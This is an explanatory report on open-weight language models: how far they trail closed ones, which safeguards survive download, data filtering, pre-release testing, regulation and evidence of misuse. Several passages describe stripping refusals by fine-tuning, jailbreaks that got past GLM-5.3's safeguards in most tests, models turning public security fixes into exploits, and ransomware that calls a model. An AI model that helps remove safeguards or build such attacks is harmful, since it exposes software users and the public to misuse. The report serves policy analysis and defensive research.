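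Blocking distillation might make less difference than closed laboratories hope. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for how GLM-5.3 could match leading American models is that its developer, Z.ai, is very good at its work. The company grew out of a university group that released its first GLM model in 2021.

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and American export controls limit the advanced chips they can buy. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. It estimates about eleven times as many for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵, but labels that figure speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it on Epoch's index. Chinese developers have therefore followed closely despite the chip shortage, perhaps because copying a known advance takes fewer experiments than discovering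 it. The shortage would hurt them more if the next advances depended mainly on larger training runs.

Release decisions could change the lag fastest, because a company can make one in a day. Every estimate here compares publicly available models, and closed laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume for the sake of argument, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Measuring the lag behind unreleased models would mean adding delays like these, although open-weight developers also take time to test and publish their models.

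Open-weight developers can hold models back too. Z.ai kept GLM-5.3's weights private for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alibaba has offered some models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a hosted service. If the Chinese government went ahead with plans to keep the most sensitive models for domestic use, offline users outside China could fall behind even while Chinese developers kept pace with frontier systems.

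The same lag in time leaves a larger gap in ability when closed models improve faster. Raschka's dates imply that the best public closed model gained fewer than 14 points on the Progress Index between 9 June and 31 August 2026, and more than 31 points between 31 August and 3 December. An open-weight model that stayed three months behind would have ended the year with a much larger gap in ability than it had in the summer.

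## Which safeguards remain once the weights are downloaded

An open-weight model may be only months behind a hosted one in ability, but most of a hosted model's safeguards run on the provider's servers and don't come with the download. The value of each kind of safeguard depends on whether it still works on the user's machine, and whether it still works if the user wants to remove it.

| Where the safeguard sits | What it does | Does it survive the download? | Does it survive a user who wants it gone? |
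|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves out dangerous material, so the model never learns it | Yes | Partly, because the user has to find the material and supply it |
| Trained behaviour | The model declines harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Filters around the model | A separate program checks prompts and answers | Only if the user installs one | No, except on closed devices such as Apple's phones |
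| Account monitoring | The provider records use and bans people | No | No |
| Updates and withdrawal | The provider changes the model or switches it off | No | No |

### What each layer does offline

Downloaded weights retain the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but people can remove it at low cost. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then download. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

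Refusals can also weaken by accident, as sometimes happens when users fine-tune a model on harmless data. Tse and colleagues say that current safeguards typically fail across a range of changes to the weights, including compression and merging, which are routine among home users.

A developer can publish a filter alongside a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, are versions of gpt-oss trained to check text against a written policy, and they work offline. A company that serves customers has good reason to install such a filter, but a private user can leave it out. Tse and colleagues still see some value in filters because they prevent accidental misuse and deter people with little skill. Hosted providers can add hidden marks to generated text and images so that others can identify them, but a local user can likewise avoid these marks by running the model without the marking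 software or retraining a model that has them built in.

Account monitoring ends once the weights are downloaded. A bank or ministry can replace it with its own records, but it then decides what counts as misuse. The developer has only indirect evidence of misuse, such as abuse of similar hosted models or altered versions that people publish.

Users also decide whether to update an open-weight model, so a fix reaches only those who install it. People who find the flaw useful will keep the unfixed version.

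### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data is the safeguard that depends least on the user's cooperation, because the model never learns the filtered material. A model that refuses to explain something still contains the information. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but they tend to obscure it instead, and a little further training brings it back.

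*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of filtering a language model's training data. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The team trained one model on all the text and removed documents related to biological weapons before training the others. It tested them on related but fairly harmless biology as a proxy for the dangerous kind.

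The team filtered the training data mostly by keyword. It removed every document in the main training set that contained at least two keywords from a list, about 8% of the total. For the final stage of training, it tried two approaches. The stricter one removed every flagged document, or 9.4% of the total. The milder one used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless, which reduced the share removed to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

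The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that didn't show them a list of possible answers. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't fall.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training. The difference was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The earlier methods quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subject did not improve. Many people fine-tune a model at home or at work without thinking about its safeguards, and filtering helps prevent them from weakening those safeguards by accident.

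### How much it costs to undo

Filtering is much less effective against a determined opponent with the right data. The 305 million tokens are about one for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in rented computing.

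That estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not much training, and they expect obtaining the text to be the real obstacle. The harmless stand-in data and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, according to their developers. Dangerous material would be harder to assemble, though it isn't clear how much an attacker would need.

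The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered about as readily as the unfiltered one. Combining filtering with one of the earlier methods blocked this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

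This weakness matters somewhat less offline, because a connected model with a search tool can look for the missing material, while the user of an offline model has to find it beforehand and load it onto the machine. O'Brien and colleagues add that anyone who can search for the material can also read it without a model's help.

The team also tried training the filtered models on false biology, as a step beyond withholding information. This barely slowed an attacker and often raised their test scores, perhaps because the false texts still taught the models the subject's vocabulary.

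### Does filtering work on larger models?

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so it matters how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and used medicine as the subject to remove. Deleting individual tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than deleting whole documents. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. With tokens deleted, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. With whole documents deleted, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th.

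Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in models that predict protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. The filter reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. When the researchers gave the models the missing sequences, even the largest recovered, at a cost of $47 to $79. The researchers already had these sequences because they had removed them from the data themselves. Both results fit the view that filtering protects a model only as long as the missing material is hard to get.

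Researchers are studying two newer ways to make recovery harder or less necessary. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers can use the excluded text during training to make a model resist learning the subject later. Other researchers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights, which a developer can delete before publishing the model. The developer could then offer the complete version to vetted users on its own servers. So far, researchers have shown this only in small models.

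### Filtering skills instead of facts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, which can be removed, while a tendency such as insulting people requires no precise knowledge and can be picked up from almost anywhere. In some experiments, models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate.

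Hacking falls somewhere in between. An attacker needs some facts about known flaws, but mostly needs to read code closely, form a theory about how it might fail and test that theory, as good programmers do when they fix bugs.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is an example of filtering in such a case. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at attacking software as the company extended its later training. It traced the improvement to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

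To measure the effect of its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

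The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. The most likely explanation is that general programming practice taught it most of what it needed to attack software. If so, a developer couldn't remove the skill completely without making the model a worse programmer, which few customers would accept.

The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* isn't quite fair, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the text their models were trained on. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it still had whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training text. The test also supplied a hint and the source code, and filtering is known to be weak when the prompt contains the missing information. A model trained from the start without security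 material might do worse, but nobody building a leading programming model has published such a test.

Moonshot's stated aim was to keep open-weight models from advancing the limits of hacking ability, not to make K3.1 Pro harmless. It says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Even by that standard, one developer's restraint has limited effect. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test, so a user who wanted a model that is better at hacking could download that instead.

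### Testing a model before release

Because refusals are easy to remove, a developer who tests only the version it plans to publish learns little about what others could make of it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tested what an attacker could do with OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release. They assumed this attacker had expert staff and at least $1 million for computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused, then trained copies to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

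They compared these copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology copy beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. The hacking copy scored below o3 throughout, and no model got through the simulated networks without hints.

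These results answered OpenAI's first question, whether an attacker could push gpt-oss to the High level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a second, whether the release would give the public much more biological ability than other open-weight models already did. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

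Most of the biology copy's improvement came from the training that stopped it refusing and from its use of a web browser. An offline copy can't browse the web, so the study probably overstates what one could do. It may understate the danger in other respects, because Wallace and colleagues had fairly small sets of training examples and simple tools, and attackers can use better methods as they appear.

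The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology collections, while o4-mini had received the full amount. The two models did about equally well in biology. Halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it, which may explain why this result differs so much from that of *Deep Ignorance*.

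Thinking Machines repeated the exercise in 2026 with its first two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It published Inkling in July but held back the smaller model's weights for more testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company ran its own tests in 17 languages and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested whether the models would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI examined general misuse and the treatment of vulnerable users.

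Thinking Machines does not count refusals as a lasting safeguard, so it also trained versions that complied with harmful requests. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions were no more dangerous than open-weight models people could already download, but it gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was.

Government evaluators also sometimes get access to a model before its weights are released. American and British evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses before Moonshot published the weights. The model completed the full 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even a one-in-ten success rate is a concern, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep trying for as long as they can afford the electricity.

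OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Moonshot all justified their releases partly by pointing to models that were already public. This is reasonable for a single release, but each new model then becomes the standard for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that small steps could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level even if no single release stands out. Avoiding this requires a fixed limit on risk as well as a comparison with existing models.

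### A decision nobody can reverse

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but can't take back weights that people have copied. In 2023, Meta's takedown requests failed to stop the spread of LLaMA. Tests done before release cover only the attacks that people had thought of by then. If a new method later makes a model dangerous, a provider that hosts the model can switch it off the same day, but a developer that has released the weights can only publish a warning.

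The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, says the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Tse and colleagues argue that developers should hold open-weight models to a lower limit on dangerous abilities than hosted ones, because no safeguard outside an open-weight model will catch what the tests missed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes several levels of openness, with each model's level depending on its demonstrated safety.

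Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights last. Thinking Machines suggests adding a stage in which customers can fine-tune a model while it stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can still watch for abuse and cut off users' access. Each stage gives defenders time to repair their systems and the developer a chance to stop the release. Once the weights are public, the earlier stages offer no further protection.

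### What can still act afterwards

After a release, the remaining controls act mainly on the organisations and equipment around a model.

| Control | What it can do after release | Does it reach a machine that never connects? |
|---|---|---|
| Model hubs | Remove files or restrict who downloads them | No, unless they act before the download |
| Licences | Let the developer sue someone who breaks the terms | In law, but the developer has to find out |
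| Chip controls | Make large servers harder to buy | Only before the owner has the chips |
| Buyers' rules | Ban certain models or require a list of those in use | Yes, if the buyer inspects the machine |
| EU duties on developers | Require documents, tests and incident reports | No |
| EU duties on deployers | Require oversight and records for certain uses | Yes, for organisations the law covers |

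Hubs such as Hugging Face are the easiest place to act, because most people download models from a few sites. A hub could check the identity of people who want a particularly dangerous model, or remove a version that someone has stripped of its safeguards. But anyone who already has the file can keep it and upload it elsewhere under another name. Tse and colleagues report that the original restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified copies.

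Licences work mainly against companies with something to lose. Moonshot could detect a well-known firm selling access to Kimi K3 without the separate agreement its licence requires, but it has no practical way to detect one person using the model on an offline computer. Even when someone causes harm with an altered model, it remains unsettled how much responsibility falls on the original developer, the person who changed the model and the person who ran it.

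Chip controls matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3 needs at least eight data-centre processors, so a government that restricts sales of those processors can limit who runs it well. However, some restricted chips still reach buyers the controls are meant to exclude, and the US government has accused Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, of using restricted Nvidia chips. The controls also don't affect models that can run on a six-year-old gaming card, and export controls don't apply to most buyers in the country that imposes them.

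In theory, a chip could enforce a safeguard offline. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved hardware could run them or only an authorised person could change them. Google already protects Gemini in a similar way on customers' isolated servers. Tse and colleagues consider the idea promising for open-weight models but note that nobody has demonstrated it at frontier scale. It would also restrict people's freedom to copy and alter the model, which leads them to choose open weights in the first place.

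Buyers can enforce rules on an isolated network more fully than any developer can. A ministry that approves every file before staff carry it in can refuse a model, demand a filter or require logs, and it can send someone to check. The proposed American ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would operate through such rules, which bind only the buyer's own staff and suppliers.

### The EU AI Act

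The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats developers of models differently from organisations that use them. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but they must still follow a copyright policy and publish the summary.

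The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define "open-source" narrowly, excluding licences that restrict use or require some users to get a separate commercial licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence should therefore qualify, but Kimi K3's probably doesn't.

The exemption also does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with a little over half that number of operations, but the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The duties come from the Act itself, not from its Code of Practice as Tse and colleagues say. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they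 comply.

These rules suit hosted models better than downloaded ones. Developers can test an open-weight model before publishing it, but they can report an incident afterwards only if they hear of it. Somebody who changes the model substantially can also become responsible as a developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a change generally counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

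Organisations that use AI have duties of their own in areas the Act calls high-risk, such as hiring and credit decisions. They must assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties still apply if a bank disconnects the server or chooses an open-weight model. The original text set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027.

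The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and it doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A hobbyist's disconnected computer and an air-gapped defence network are therefore largely outside the Act, although criminal law still applies to the hobbyist and military rules to the network.

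## Whether offline use helps people do harm

Laws and safeguards have little effect on a private user with a disconnected computer. This is dangerous only if the model makes some harmful act easier. Open-weight models do so for some kinds of harm, most clearly hacking and faked sexual images. There is much less evidence that going offline adds to the danger. An offline user is hard to detect or stop, but so is anyone who runs a model locally, and disconnecting also cuts the user off from useful online tools.

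### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that the debate over open weights should focus on marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search. For example, a model's instructions for picking a lock add almost no risk if a library book has equally good ones.

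Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for analysing whether open models increase the risk of misuse. A researcher names the threat and the people behind it, works out how much of that harm already happens, identifies existing defences, presents evidence that open models make things worse, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Of seven earlier studies of misuse, six were incomplete by this standard. None of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

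Whether offline use helps people do harm depends heavily on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because people get around their safeguards too.

### Four options for an attacker

Somebody who wants a model's help with a crime has four main options.

| Option | Ability | Speed and tools | Who can see the requests? | Can anyone cut the user off? |
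|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | Highest, but filters block some requests | Fast, with web search | The provider | Yes |
| Hosted open-weight model | Several months behind | Fast, with web search | The hosting company | Yes, but other companies offer the same model |
| Local model on a connected machine | Depends on the hardware | Usually slower, with web search | Nobody, though web searches leave traces | No |
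| Local model on an offline machine | Same as above | Usually slower, with only the files on the machine | Nobody without access to the machine | No |

Closed models are the most capable, but their filters prevent attackers from using the models' full ability. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart compared Kimi K3 with closed models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine for running web code. The most capable closed models ran code of their choice using an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so with none. However, the evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer filters, which the public can't do.

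*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the Fable episode in June showed that people can find ways around Anthropic's safeguards too. Still, when a closed provider blocks a request, an open-weight model may be the strongest one an attacker can use.

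An attacker doesn't have to run GLM-5.2 at home to misuse it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw. Those ten tasks stated no malicious purpose, and security professionals do the same work legitimately. A company that hosts the model can still keep records and close an attacker's account. An attacker worried about that can rent a server and load the weights onto it. The model's developer then can't see how the model is used, although the rental company still has a record of the customer.

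An attacker who runs a model locally does not need an account with a provider, but does have to buy hardware. The best models that a single graphics card can run are probably six to ten months behind the frontier.

Disconnecting the machine adds less than that. It leaves no web searches for others to see and stops the software from sending anything out, but the model also can't look up missing information or act on another computer. Most crimes need a connection at some point, whether to send a fraudulent message, break into a network or publish a picture. A fully offline model can help somebody prepare, but the result has to reach a connected machine to do this kind of harm, and defenders then have a chance to notice it.

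### Turning security fixes into attacks

Mozilla puts security fixes into the Firefox browser's public source code before it releases the version that contains them. During this interval, which security specialists call the patch gap, an attacker can study a fix, work out what flaw it repairs and attack people who still have the old version. Until recently, few attackers could do this, because it took either a lot of time and expertise or access to a restricted frontier model.

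*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox. The goal was a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model received the Firefox version under attack, a few simple tools and everything public by the release date. The team told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it did the rest without help. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model first had to work out which changes concerned security.

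GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. A criminal could probably skip some of that work but not all of it. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. The team reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attempts should be harder. The team also spent about $100,000 on Chrome without producing a working attack, though they think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

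None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, refused or blocked any of this. The team had described the work as a security exercise, and a real attacker could make the same claim. An attacker would therefore not have needed to run the model offline to avoid being stopped.

The same attack apparently wouldn't need live web access on a home computer once the source code was on the disk, since the test environment was also offline. Speed is a bigger problem. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens of GLM-5.2's work on a simulated network cost about $46. If GLM-5.3 costs roughly the same, $1,000 buys about two billion tokens. Most of these would be text the model rereads at each step, but if just 1% were new text, the model would have to generate 20 million tokens.

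A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion weights. The jyn.dev blog post *a year to fix security* cites a test in which it ran at about 20 tokens per second on a graphics card costing roughly $6,000. At that speed, writing 20 million tokens would take nearly 12 days. Firefox now ships updates every week, so the patch gap would often have closed before the model finished. An attacker with a large server could work much faster.

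Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and that Anthropic's public models could build some too with their safeguards off. But Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and kept the safeguards on its public models. GLM-5.3 made the skill of turning fixes into exploits available to anybody. The skill is useful to criminals because most attacks target known flaws that companies haven't yet fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

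Open-weight models are less reliable at longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. CAISI notes that this network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even the successful runs are little evidence of how the models would do against well-guarded companies.

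Open-weight models are cheaper, though. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6, while GLM-5.2 would cost $6.12 at Z.ai's prices. Someone who attacks thousands of poorly defended targets may care more about price than about breaching the hardest targets.

### Malware that calls a model

In August 2025 the security company ESET found PromptLock, a piece of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands money to release them). Ordinary ransomware comes with its instructions already written, but PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, run through Ollama, to write them during an attack. Instructions that vary between attacks can be harder for security software to predict.

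ESET called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware but had not seen it used in a real attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* explains that the malware came from an academic study of what language models could do in such attacks. PromptLock therefore shows that ransomware can use a language model, but it is not evidence that criminals are doing this.

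PromptLock is also a poor example of an offline attack, because it needs a network. The model file takes up several gigabytes, and iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware* reports that the malware doesn't try to download it. Instead, the attacker can run the model on their side and connect the infected machine to it.

This design frees the attacker from depending on a model provider. A provider hosting the model might notice the malware's requests and close the account, which would disable every copy of the malware at once. OpenAI can't cut off access to a copy of gpt-oss on somebody else's server.

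### Biology

In biology, the main fear is that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning the model reduces the skill, time or money a person needs.

The largest public trial found that language models gave novices little help with laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless stand-in as the product. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

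Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The people with models did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, but the difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further before failing. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the people with models than of those without.

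Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but not against a modest one. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models and 12% of the others to finish.

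The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the best open-weight models of December 2026 are stronger than the hosted models it tested. The participants were mostly students with four hours of training in using a model, and more skilled users may get more help from one.

There is little newer evidence. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial in which novices used either Kimi K3 or Beam, the company's own open-weight model with 501 billion weights. Neither model gave them material uplift, but the sample was small and included an outlier, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect. It has the advantage of testing two models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that developers' own trials usually assess only one, which makes it hard to tell what a new release adds.

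CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. In the laboratory trial, however, people lacked more than information. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. A novice working entirely offline would lose access to YouTube and have a weaker model.

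Trained biologists are a separate concern, and many of the AI tools they might misuse are already open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that 82.5% of 57 leading AI tools for biology had at least one open-source component. Among the tools classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. For a person who can use such tools, another open-weight chat model may add little to their ability to do harm.

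### Fraud and abusive images

Fraud doesn't require a strong model, since one that fits on a laptop can write a convincing fake message from a bank. A fraudster therefore gives up little ability by working locally, and has no provider account that could be closed. But writing the message was never the hardest part. It still has to get through email filters, which Kapoor and colleagues point out can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and the fraudster has to collect the money without being caught.

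Faked sexual images are the clearest case of harm from open weights, though they come from image generators rather than language models. People made such images with Photoshop long before these models existed, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram used older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open models add considerable risk. Someone can fine-tune a model on pictures of a particular person, and once that version is public, people with no technical skill can use it.

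Offline use matters more here than in hacking. Many of these image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and making a picture doesn't require web access. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then make such images offline with no chance of detection. Kapoor and colleagues add that the volume of these images may overwhelm the police.

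The models are already on people's devices, but websites can still remove the pictures, and hubs can take down models tuned specifically to make them.

### What nobody can see

Hosted providers know about misuse because they keep records. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic had noticed the activity on its own service and closed the accounts.

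Nobody keeps records of how offline models are misused. Misuse is usually discovered only if police seize a device, analysts examine malware, or the people involved talk about it. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. That is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how many people went on to attack anyone or where they ran the model.

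Analysts could link the PromptLock malware to a language model only because it called the model while running. If a criminal had instead used the same model beforehand to write ordinary malware, the program might have contained no sign of the model. The samples came from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, so ESET could not immediately tell who had made them or why.

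A short list of known cases is weak evidence of how common offline misuse is. If each case had only a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 cases was publicly known. The results of misuse are harder to hide than the tools. A hospital notices when ransomware locks its files, whether or not a model wrote the code. A very large increase in successful attacks would therefore show up in the number of victims, although it might be impossible to tell how much of the increase came from offline models.

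The lack of records also distorts comparisons between hosted and local models. Most documented cases of misuse involve hosted models, but this would be true even if attackers used both kinds equally, because only hosted providers can search their records for it.

### Lasting access for attackers

People who consider open weights dangerous can point out that closed models give defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. AISI describes the period before the same ability becomes available without safeguards as a chance for defenders to prepare. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and Fasano and colleagues consider it comparable to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits by itself.

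*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. Once the delay ended, anyone with a copy of Z.ai's model could keep it. An attacker can also improve that copy with new tools and training.

The danger also lasts because old security flaws can go unfixed for years. Companies often delay fixes because they have to test them and may need to shut down systems to install them. A model that can exploit the flaws of 2026 will still be able to exploit them in 2030 on any machine that nobody has updated.

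### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so they can check the code before release and watch for signs of an attack. Fixing a flaw also protects against anyone who might have exploited it, with or without AI. Attackers and defenders have long used automated tools to find flaws, and those tools became a normal part of making software safer.

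Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Of these, 1,097 were of medium to high severity, and some dated back about 40 years. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do security work without a provider's filter misclassifying it as an attack.

The best-documented gains, however, come from closed models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how AI analysis helped find ways out of the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain a harmful web page. Older automated methods rarely find such flaws. Epoch AI reports that after Anthropic and OpenAI began helping defenders, notable organisations published around 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. These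 results show that strong models help defenders, but they are weaker evidence for publishing the weights, because the defenders got this help from models whose weights were not published.

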